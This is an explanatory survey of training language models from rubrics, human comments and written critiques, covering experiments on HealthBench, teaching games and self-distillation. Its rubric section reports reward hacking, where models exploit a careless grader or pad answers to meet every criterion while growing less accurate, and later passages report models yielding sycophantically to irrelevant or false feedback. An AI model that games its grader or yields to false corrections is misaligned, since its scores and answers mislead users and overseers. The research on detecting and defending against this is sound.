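Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The rubric below is invented for the question "How do I make green tea?" and uses the weights from Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends water below boiling point | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Gives a steeping time | Important | 0.7 | No |
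| Suggests warming the cup | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids claiming that green tea has no caffeine | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

This response earns 2.2 of a possible 2.9, so its reward is 0.76. In another version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. This usually worked better than the fixed weights, but it is harder to see where the rating comes from.

The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. In one comparison, a model trained on plain ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. Letting the grader see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and a rubric written without a reference answer did about as well, at 32.0%. A rubric based on the reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. Much of the improvement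 therefore came from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, and turning it into criteria added about four points. General criteria applied to every question, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria specific to each question.

HealthBench favors this method because it also scores answers by rubric, and in the main experiments its grader was GPT-4o-mini, the same model that had supplied the rewards. On a multiple-choice science exam, which has neither problem, the method's advantage over plain ratings was smaller, at up to 7% in relative terms.

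Rubrics are also useful where a program can check the answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise false steps in mathematical solutions even when the answer is right, which would catch the pupil who crossed out the sixes.

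### Better marks for worse answers

Pupils who know the marking criteria can write just to meet them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways this happens with rubrics. A careless grader may give credit for criteria the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric leaves something out.

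To study careless grading, researchers trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked its decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected, which rose from 39% to 65%. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. With a more accurate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score improved until the end of training.

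The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors, but both made the same kinds. They gave credit when a response met half of a two-part criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or mentioned something related. For example, they might accept "don't let the tea stand too long" as a steeping time.

The other problem remained even with a good grader. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the three stronger models compare its answers with those of the model before training. The stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness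 and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

The likely reason is that a rubric's author can list what a good answer should include but not every way it could go wrong. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that rewarded a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required the grader to verify a fact or penalised something unwanted carried 8.6%. During training, the model's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. In the tea example, adding a steeping time would raise the reward to 1 even if the same sentence made a false claim about black tea.

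Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation, and that they didn't test whether a better-balanced rubric would prevent the decline. Their judges were language models, which may make the same mistakes as one another, although they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed among themselves. Even so, the same three judges reversed their verdict without the rubric, which is hard to explain unless the rubric missed much of what their verdicts otherwise depended on.

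### Defences

The most obvious defence is a better grader. In the medical and science experiments, the stronger grader at least halved the loss of overall quality, but it costs considerably more to run. *RubricArmor* (2026) notes that using several reward models together is another common precaution.

A developer can also stop training before the damage begins. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability the model assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The training reward gave no such warning. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward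 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for such warning systems. They give the grader a known bias so that they can tell when a model starts to exploit it.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to specialise in a few easy ones. But this can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, so it doesn't address the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found. *RubricArmor* instead looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. Developers can also revise a rubric during training, as new faults appear or an expert comments on the answers. That takes more of the expert's time, but a teacher would also revise her criteria if her pupils met them all and still wrote bad essays.

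## What people say when they teach, and when telling beats showing

A developer writes a rubric before the learner answers, but most teachers also comment on what the learner has just done, with remarks such as "good job", "you should have gone left" or "the pink ones are worth more". A machine can infer a reward function from these comments if it can work out what each one refers to. Teachers can also use words instead of a demonstration, which works well for complicated rules but badly when teacher and learner share no terms for what matters.

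### Three kinds of comment

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) recorded what people say when they can comment however they like. They paired 208 people as teachers and learners in a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around and collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points, depending on its colour and form, but only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could send the learner any message.

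Evaluative comments, such as "Keep it up excellent", judge what the learner did. Imperative comments say what the learner should have done, as in "Top left would have been better". Descriptive comments say what is valuable, as in "The light-blue squares are high valued". Teachers made evaluative comments in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and imperative ones in only 6%, probably because it is harder to spell out the best route than to name the best shapes. They relied on descriptions early on, moved towards praise as the learner improved, and went back to describing when scores dropped in the sixth round.

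TAMER and COACH, which accept only praise and punishment, would therefore miss the comments that people use most when a learner is struggling.

### From a comment to a reward function

Sumers and colleagues break every comment down into a sentiment and the features it is about. In their game, the features are the nine combinations of colour and form, and the teacher's reward function gives each one a weight. The learner assumes that

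ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

ζ is how positive the comment is, which a standard sentiment program scores from −30 to 30. The weight w_k is what the teacher thinks shape k is worth, and f_k is the share of the comment that concerns it. The shares come from what the learner has just collected if the comment is evaluative, from the shapes in the corner the teacher mentions if it is imperative, and from the shapes she names if it is descriptive. The learner initially estimates every weight as 0 and updates its estimates with Bayes' rule after each comment. This is inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner infers the weights from comments instead of actions.

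Suppose the learner collects three pink circles and one blue square, and the teacher writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores +17. With the researchers' settings, the estimate for pink circles rises to 19.8 and the one for blue squares to 6.6. The blue square gets some of the credit just because the learner picked it up. Now the teacher adds that blue squares are bad, which scores −16. The estimate for blue squares falls to −15.5, and the one for pink circles rises to 26.9, because they now have to account for all of the earlier praise. (These numbers exceed the game's limit of 10 points because sentiment has its own scale, but the learner only has to decide which shapes to prefer.)

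Sumers and colleagues built three artificial learners. The literal one works as described, using keyword lists to recognise "magenta" as pink. The pragmatic one adds two assumptions about how people talk. The first is that a teacher who mentions something without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", probably means that it is good. The second is that anything she doesn't mention probably isn't worth collecting, so the learner lowers its estimates for every shape she left out. The third learner is a small neural network trained on recorded lessons to predict the weights from a comment and the shapes collected.

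The researchers tested the artificial learners on comments recorded from the human pairs, and then with 148 new people as live teachers. The scores are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds:

| Learner | Recorded comments | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner came close to human performance, even though the human learners could see their own scores and the machines couldn't. Live teachers helped more in later rounds, as they responded to their learner's mistakes. The pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptions. In a separate test with only descriptive comments, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2 and the literal one 40.6. The network misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

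The assumption that the teacher is helpful worked here, although it backfired when robots watched human demonstrations. Both assumptions were simple and came from general principles of conversation. The first also matched what teachers had often written. The researchers tuned the second for this game, so another task might need different settings.

Keyword lists are enough for nine kinds of shape but not for a kitchen. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, replaced them with a language model. Their learner plays a video game without knowing its rules and weighs each possible set of rules T by

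P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

where E is what has happened in the game so far and L is advice from an earlier player. To estimate P(L | T), the researchers give the language model the rules T, ask it for advice to a new player, and measure the probability it assigns to the exact words the learner received. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable under rules in which yellow kills the player. Across ten games, human advice reduced the median number of attempts this learner needed from 2.5 to 1.25, and the number that human players needed from 4 to 2.25. When the language model played the games by itself, advice made no significant difference.

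### Instructions and descriptions

A teacher who knows what she wants can tell the learner what to do or what is valuable. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) show that the better choice depends on how long the learner will act alone. Their example is a guide who advises a tourist on picking mushrooms. A green mushroom is worth 2 points, a red one 0 and a blue one −2. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and a solid pattern changes nothing. The tourist picks one of three mushrooms while the guide is there, and may then visit other patches without her.

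The guide sends one message. An instruction names a mushroom to take, and if a later patch doesn't have it, the tourist picks at random. A description gives the value of one colour or pattern. If the tourist visits H patches in all, the average reward per patch is

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where U_present is the reward the tourist can expect in the first patch after hearing the message, and U_future is the average reward in an unknown later patch. The larger H is, the more the later patches count.

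Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). To keep the sums simple, assume that the tourist always takes the mushroom that looks best and picks at random when several look equally good. The instruction to take the spotted red one earns 1 point now. A later patch of three contains that kind only a third of the time, so the instruction earns an average of just 0.25 there. "Blue is −2" leaves the tourist to choose between the two reds, which earns 0.5 now, but it earns 0.96 in each later patch. "Green is +2" is no help in a patch without green mushrooms, but it earns 1.29 in each later one. The expected totals are:

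| Message | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.50 | 1.46 | 3.39 |
| "Green is +2" | 0.00 | 1.29 | 3.86 |

The guide should give the instruction if the tourist will visit one patch, warn about blue if there are two, and recommend green if there are four. Sumers and colleagues simulated all 84 possible first patches and got the same general result. Instructions were best for a tourist who visited a single patch, and descriptions were better for tourists who went on to other patches alone. Instructions became more valuable when there were more mushrooms to choose from, because the guide can always pick out the best mushroom with an instruction but often can't by giving the value of a single feature.

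People seem to understand this without seeing the formula. In an experiment, 99 people wrote 2,772 messages to tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit two or four.

A learner can exploit this habit. The researchers compared a literal tourist with a pragmatic one, which infers what reward function would have led a helpful guide to send this message. The pragmatic tourist also infers how far ahead the guide was thinking, since an instruction suggests that she had only the current patch in mind. Learning from the human messages, the literal tourist averaged 0.79 per later patch and the pragmatic one 0.94, while perfect knowledge would earn 1.75. A version that always assumed the guide was thinking of one patch earned 0.83, and one that always assumed four earned 0.91. A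 version that was told the true number earned 0.93, slightly less than the pragmatic tourist, because people didn't follow the theory exactly. So a learner that stays uncertain about what its teacher is doing can avoid some of the damage that Milli and Dragan found when a robot wrongly assumed it was being taught.

All of the pragmatic tourist's gain came from instructions. It earned 0.42 more than the literal tourist after an instruction but 0.07 less after a description. A literal tourist who is told to take one mushroom learns nothing about the others, which leaves a lot to infer. With descriptions, the pragmatic tourist expected guides to exaggerate, for example by saying spots were worth +2 to make sure the tourist took a spotted mushroom, but people almost always gave the true value. At least in this game, the best learner would take descriptions literally and look for further meaning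 only in instructions.

### Showing against telling

A description can convey a general rule in one sentence, while a demonstration shows only one case of it. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, tested when this matters. They had 208 pairs of people play another collecting game, with eight kinds of object that differed in colour, shape and whether they were filled or hollow. Each kind was worth +1 or −1. Half of the teachers sent chat messages after each of ten rounds, and the others replayed the round while the learner watched. At the end, the learners stated what each kind was worth.

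The simplest rules depended on one feature, such as "blue is good". A harder one made filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes good. A teacher can type that rule in a few words, but a learner who watches someone collect those shapes has to notice that colour and filling matter only in combination. The researchers' statistical model implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with chat as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the intermediate ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker. For example, learners might conclude that all triangles were good if the teacher collected mostly triangles.

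People already know the word "blue", so these results might reflect thousands of years of language rather than an advantage of telling itself. Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, controlled for this by using pairs of neural networks that had to invent their own language. The teacher knew what every colour and shape was worth, and the student had to pick the most valuable of three objects. Some teachers sent up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 that had no meaning at first. Others showed the student two choices they would make themselves. Each pair trained together on 128,000 games.

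With three colours and three shapes, demonstrations worked better than language in situations that had not come up in training. With four, five or six of each, language worked better. Language became only slightly less effective at six, while demonstrations became steadily less effective as the game grew, because two examples cover a smaller share of a larger game. There are 84 possible sets of three objects in the smallest game and 7,140 in the largest, but a message that means "red is good" applies to all of them.

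The result for the easiest game needs some caution. That game has only 36 possible value assignments, and the networks trained on 80% of them. Language did as well as demonstrations on the assignments used in training but worse on new ones, so the network pairs had probably memorised messages instead of developing general ones. Among the human pairs, who didn't have to invent words, demonstrations had no advantage even for the simplest rules.

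Yu and colleagues also varied how much the teacher had learned. When the teacher had trained on only 5% of the possible assignments, students who saw demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received messages still did well above it. In one such run, the teacher used only two different messages across all situations, so it couldn't have been stating exact values. Each message must have conveyed something rough but useful, such as which colours tend to be good.

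### When words fail

Telling works only if the teacher can name what matters. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues hid the objects' colours, shapes and fillings from some teachers, who could see only which objects were good. This hardly affected teachers who demonstrated, since they could still collect the good objects and let the learner work out what these had in common. Teachers who wrote messages had to use phrases such as "top left the top 2 are negative", which were useless in the next round. Even with the simplest rules, their learners scored lower than those who watched demonstrations.

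*Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) found that in an earlier version of the game, learners averaged 100 points with chat and 98 with demonstrations when the teacher could see the same colours and shapes as they did. When she saw only the values, the chat score fell to 59, which is also what people scored without a teacher, while the score with demonstrations was 105. A household robot could cause the same problem if its cameras and software represent the kitchen in terms its owner doesn't know.

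Showing and telling also divide the work differently between teacher and learner. In the 2023 study, when the rule was of intermediate difficulty, teachers who demonstrated found the game easy but their learners found it hard. When teachers sent messages, both teacher and learner found it easy if the teacher could name the features and hard if she couldn't. Telling takes effort because the teacher must find the right words, whereas a demonstrator can just do the task well, as happened in three quarters of the demonstrations.

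Some skills are also hard to put into words. In the video games that Colas and colleagues used, advice helped people least where success depended on quick reactions and precise movements, because knowing that missiles are dangerous doesn't teach a player to dodge them. Music, dance, surgery and cooking have large technical vocabularies, but their teachers still rely heavily on showing.

Advice can also be wrong, as it was in 11% of the messages from human players. One message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the artificial learner who received it both avoided green blocks for their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average. By contrast, the preschoolers who stopped exploring a toy after a lesson had learned something true about it. The artificial learner was also worse than people at using analogies such as "orange is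 like terminator" and general tips such as taking time to look for safe patterns.

Stating a rule, even a correct one, can hinder a learner who is meant to work out rules from examples. *Watch and Learn* (2026) describes training a vision-language model to infer the rule behind sets of example pictures with answers. The model improved by 17 and 22 points on the two reported measures when the prompts never stated the rule, but by only about 12 points on each when the same prompts also stated it. With the rule in the prompt, the model learned to read it and relied less on the pictures, which left it less prepared for tasks that didn't state the rule.

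## Training language models on written feedback

Suppose a language model has to find a path through a grid and answers that no path exists. Ordinary RL gives the answer a reward of 0 and penalizes every word equally. A teacher could write that the model overlooked a free square. That comment locates the mistake and suggests how to fix it, but an algorithm that trains on numbers can't use it.

Language models can often correct an answer after reading a written comment on it. But the correction lasts only as long as the conversation, and users want a good answer the first time, so researchers have tried several ways to make the effect permanent. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges these methods by how much of the comment they keep. Some train on its full text, while others reduce it to a score for each step or a choice between two responses.

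### Training on the revised answer

Scheurer and colleagues developed an early method in 2022 and 2023. The model reads a task, its own first answer and a comment, and writes a revision. If the revision is better, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce it from the task alone. Tayal and colleagues describe a later variant that leaves the comment in the prompt during training, so the model learns which correction goes with which comment. *A Brief Overview* (2026) lists methods in which a compiler error or a failed test replaces the comment.

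Fine-tuning of this kind learns nothing from revisions that fail. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, replaced it with RL. They call their version self-distillation, because the model that has read the comment teaches the same model without it. It works as follows:

1. The learner answers a problem several times, and a program or a judge scores each answer.
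2. If an answer is wrong, the teacher writes a comment of under 200 words that ends with a verdict.
3. The learner reads the problem, its answer and the comment, and writes a fresh solution that mentions neither the comment nor the earlier attempt.
4. Training makes this revision more or less likely as a reply to the problem alone.

The size and direction of the last step depend on the revision's advantage:

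A = R(revision) − average R(first answers)

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one of eight first answers is right, and comments turn the other seven into right answers too. Subtracting the average R of the first answers gives each revision an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The more usual choice is to subtract the average R of the revisions, which is 1 here. Every advantage would then be 0, and the model would learn nothing even though the comments had worked every time. With the first answers as the baseline, a failed revision also affects training, because its advantage is −0.125.

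Song and colleagues omit a correction that the theory requires. The revisions come from a model that was given the comment, so an unbiased method would weight each revision by its probability without the comment divided by its probability with it. This ratio is the product of the ratios for each word. For a 200-word revision, the weight is about 0.00004 (0.95²⁰⁰) if each word is 5% less likely without the comment, and about 17,000 if each is 5% more likely, so a few revisions would dominate the training. Omitting the weights introduces a bias, but in tests it made training more stable and the final model more accurate.

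One example is a grid of five rows and six columns. The learner starts in the top left corner and has to reach a square in the fourth row, second column. In its first answer, it moved one square right, claimed that it could go no further, and concluded "infeasible". The teacher replied that the square below was free and traced the way down to the target. The learner then correctly answered "right, down, down, down". The comment had practically given the path away, but this doesn't matter for training, because self-distillation makes that solution more likely when the learner sees only the grid. With ordinary RL, the learner got stuck answering "infeasible" whatever the grid looked like.

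### Learning to predict the comment

The second method that Song and colleagues propose uses the same grid, the same wrong answer and the same comment, but trains on the comment itself. The model sees the grid and its answer "infeasible", and has to write what the teacher wrote. Training minimises

−log p(comment | problem, answer)

alongside ordinary RL on both attempts. A model that can predict that the teacher will point to the free square has to take account of that square, and the same parameters also produce its answers.

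Like step scores, comments are most valuable where right answers are rare. On Binary Matrix, a puzzle where the task is to find each cell's distance from the nearest zero, the untrained model succeeded once in a thousand attempts. The other 999 would each have received a comment. Song and colleagues prove, for a simplified model and a fixed set of attempts, that comments can change parts of the model that rare rewards barely change. The proof doesn't show that the answers get better, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

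The learner in these experiments was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the comments. All scores below are for a first answer without any comment. They are percentages, except for the two writing tests, which use a scale from 1 to 10.

| Test | Before training | Feedback Descent | RL, one attempt | RL, two attempts with a comment | Self-distillation | Comment prediction |
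|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 5.5 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 3.5 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6 | 41.5 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6 | 42.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
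| LitBench | 4.20 | 8.25 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.30 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying. The names in brackets are the training problem sets. Feedback Descent improves text by repeated comparison without changing the model's weights. Both new methods came out ahead on every test. They more than doubled the accuracy of ordinary RL on two of the three puzzles, but the gains on competition mathematics were a few points, and AIME has only 30 questions.

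The model in the column for two attempts with a comment also saw comments throughout training and earned reward for using them. On most tests, its first answers were still about as good as those of a model that had never seen a comment, which is why a special method is needed. Binary Matrix is a large exception that the general argument doesn't explain.

Song and colleagues also replaced each comment with a single sentence stating whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, so the model had been learning from the content of the comments, not just from whether the answer was correct. A model trained to predict comments can also comment on its own answers and revise them. In a test with up to five rounds of revision, most of the improvement came in the early rounds.

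### Weighing each word twice

Self-distillation can also work without a revised answer. The model rereads its original answer and calculates how likely each word was, once with the comment in view and once without. The difference is that word's advantage:

A_t = log π(y_t | problem, comment, earlier words) − log π(y_t | problem, earlier words)

In the grid example, "infeasible" might have had a probability of 0.9 before the comment and 0.1 after it. Its advantage would be log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, so training would lower its probability. A word that is equally likely before and after the comment has an advantage of 0, so training doesn't push its probability up or down. One comment therefore gives every word its own score, much as a process reward model scores every step.

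In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on 282 mathematics problems, using a plain reward, a reference solution or a step-by-step critique from a larger model. On 30 test problems, the model was right 19.7% of the time with the reward, 30.6% with the reference solution and 35.8% with the critique. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same 30 problems to choose the best point in training for each method.

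The scores for individual words make the result more convincing. When the model could see the reference solution, it gave a lower probability to nearly every word it had written, even in a correct answer, because the reference was worded differently. The critique avoided this only if it copied the correct steps word for word and rewrote the first wrong one. If it only remarked that a step was correct, the method lowered that step's probability too. A pupil would have taken the remark as approval, but the method measures how probable each word is once the model has read the critique, and a model gives high probability to words it has just read.

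*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) reports a similar contrast. When a model had read a critique, its predictions at the errors shifted towards phrases that begin a self-correction. This did not happen when the same model had only the solution. The critic can be weaker than the learner. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weaker model's comments only have to point in a useful direction, and the stronger model supplies the knowledge. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher lists the errors and the learner writes the correction from the last one. As in DAgger, the learner then trains on situations it gets itself into.

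### Practising with a teacher

Two papers from Google DeepMind, both published in February 2026, train a model to make better use of comments during a conversation, whereas the methods described so far aim at a better first answer. The student attempts a problem that a program can check. If the student fails, a teacher that can see the solution or the test results gives a hint, and the student tries again. The conversation is rewarded only if the student eventually solves the problem, and RL strengthens whatever the student did in successful conversations. The teacher can be a copy of the same model, since its advantage comes from the extra information it sees.

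Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, first checked that the teacher wasn't just giving the answer away, and found signs of this in 0.3% of cases. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics. With a teacher's help, it came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult set of problems. With a teacher in three other subjects, its success rates changed as follows:

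| Task | Before | RL on single answers | RL on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The average rose by seven points, mostly because of the language puzzles. The researchers also tried ten interactive tasks without a teacher, such as poker and finding a way through a maze. On these tasks the average rose from 46.9 to 51.7, and the model did better than both alternatives on seven of the ten. Its code editing score fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

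Before this training, the model sometimes repeated a wrong answer word for word after a precise correction. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) suggests that one cause is that the faulty answer stays in the context of an ordinary conversation, where it can lead the model to make the same mistake again. Editing the faulty passage directly, so that the model continued from the corrected text, worked better than commenting on it.

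In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 2,000 olympiad problems. Training conversations had at most four turns, and each extra turn reduced the reward by 30%. In tests, the model kept improving for ten turns. Training on mathematics helped it use feedback on code, and vice versa. RL worked better than fine-tuning on successful conversations. A stronger teacher helped noticeably more during testing but made little difference in training, so a model can apparently learn to use feedback from a teacher no more capable than itself.

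The skill also carried over to a different kind of conversation. When a simulated user stated mathematics problems in full, the original model solved 92.0% of them, a model trained on single answers solved 94.4%, and one trained on conversations solved 94.1%. When the user revealed each problem piece by piece, the original model solved 62.7%, the model trained on single answers 63.7%, and the model trained on conversations 69.9%.

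The best response to such a user is a question, but this training only slowly taught the model to ask one. Cook and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage. They took conversations in which the student had answered wrongly and replaced some of the wrong answers with useful questions, which the model wrote after seeing the solution. After fine-tuning on the edited conversations and then RL, the model was more than five times as likely as the original to ask for clarification.

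### Teaching the grader instead

Stories and research plans have no answer that a program can check. An expert can judge them, but can't judge the hundred thousand or so that RL may need. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert comment on a small sample and used the comments to improve a cheaper grader, which then supplied the rewards.

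In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI alignment research. Each model also served as its own grader, and a stronger Claude model acted as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton measure every other method by the share of this improvement it achieves.

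The easiest way to pass the expert's comments on to the grader is through its prompt. A strong model compares ten of the expert's written assessments with the grader's own and writes a rubric to correct the differences. The policy trains against the improved grader until the scores the expert gives in spot checks start to fall. Then the expert comments on fresh samples, and a new rubric replaces the old one. The alternative is to fine-tune the grader until it writes assessments like the expert's.

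| Grader | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8% | 39% |
| Rubric in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more assessments | 100%, with 3 times fewer | – |

For stories, the rubrics required about 3,000 assessments in all, mostly to choose between rubrics and detect when training had gone too far. Almost all of the gain came from the first rubric. The rubrics did not help with research plans, where the unchanged grader did slightly better. A rubric may have added little to what Haiku 4.5 had already learned. Fine-tuning worked for both stories and research plans.

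The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. A grader trained only on the scores began to mislead the policy within 200 training steps of each update, even though it learned from as many assessments as the best fine-tuned grader. Another version applied self-distillation to the grader. It read the expert's comment without the score, wrote its own assessment, and was then trained to write that assessment without the comment. It did as well as a grader that also had the scores. An expert could therefore say what is good or bad about a story without deciding whether it deserves 70 or 75. The evidence comes from two tasks, with one or two training runs for each method.

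### Did the comment do the work?

A model that improves after a comment might have improved anyway, because it got another try. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of comments from that of retrying by pairing thirteen open models as students and teachers and allowing ten attempts at each problem. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by 20.7 points when students retried without comments, 24.7 points when they commented on their own work, and 36.9 points when each had its best teacher. On programming and two kinds of puzzle, retrying alone also achieved about half the gain of the best teacher.

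A good revision doesn't prove that the model used the comment. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played pupils with a particular misconception. The stronger models corrected themselves even when the comment addressed a different misconception.

This weakens the case for the dialogue papers more than for Song and colleagues, who showed that full comments teach more than a verdict alone. A student that has merely learned to stop repeating itself would also do better over ten turns. Cook and colleagues have some evidence against this simple explanation. In their trained model, the probability of the correct answer tended to rise after each teacher turn, but it showed no clear trend in the original model. Cupiał and colleagues also found that results depended more on which model was the student than on which was the teacher, which supports training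 students to use comments.

A student may lose what it gained in one conversation by the next, and Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't turned these gains into lasting knowledge. They found, as Song and colleagues had, that training a model to predict the teacher's comments helps. A model trained this way could criticise and correct its own answers, and it even outperformed a model that had a teacher with access to the solution.

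### Comments from real people

In nearly all of these experiments the teacher was a language model, which comments on every answer, at length and in the expected format. People do this less reliably. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) used real users' follow-up messages from 14,000 conversations with chatbots. In one example, a user asks for "yes" or "no", gets a whole sentence, and complains. The method compares the probability the model gives each word of its answer with and without the complaint in view, and this penalises the superfluous words.

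The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for general helpfulness rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The 4-billion-parameter model improved more on helpfulness, from 37.9 to 46.1, but lost 1.2 points on hard mathematics and coding questions. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the chatbots' answers from the same conversations lowered its helpfulness score to 18.9, so the benefit must have come from the users' replies.

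These conversations were also the most useful 3% of a larger collection, chosen because users had expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. With a random selection, the larger model's helpfulness score rose only to 50.7. Irrelevant messages seem to do little harm, though. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 × 4 is, the words of the email remain about as likely as before, so the model barely changes.

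### When the comment is wrong

A wrong comment is more dangerous than an irrelevant one. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes chemistry models that were told their answer was wrong whether or not it was. The models treated the comment as an instruction to change the answer. They abandoned 22 to 32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a model that initially answered 50 of 100 questions correctly would lose 11 to 16 right answers and gain about three.

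Wrong feedback does more harm when it comes with a plausible justification. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models exercises together with a wrong answer and various justifications for it. The most harmful justification by far was a mistaken solution that another model had actually produced. Models that reasoned well were only slightly harder to mislead. This matters for all the methods above that use a model as the teacher, because the teacher's mistakes are likely to be similarly plausible.

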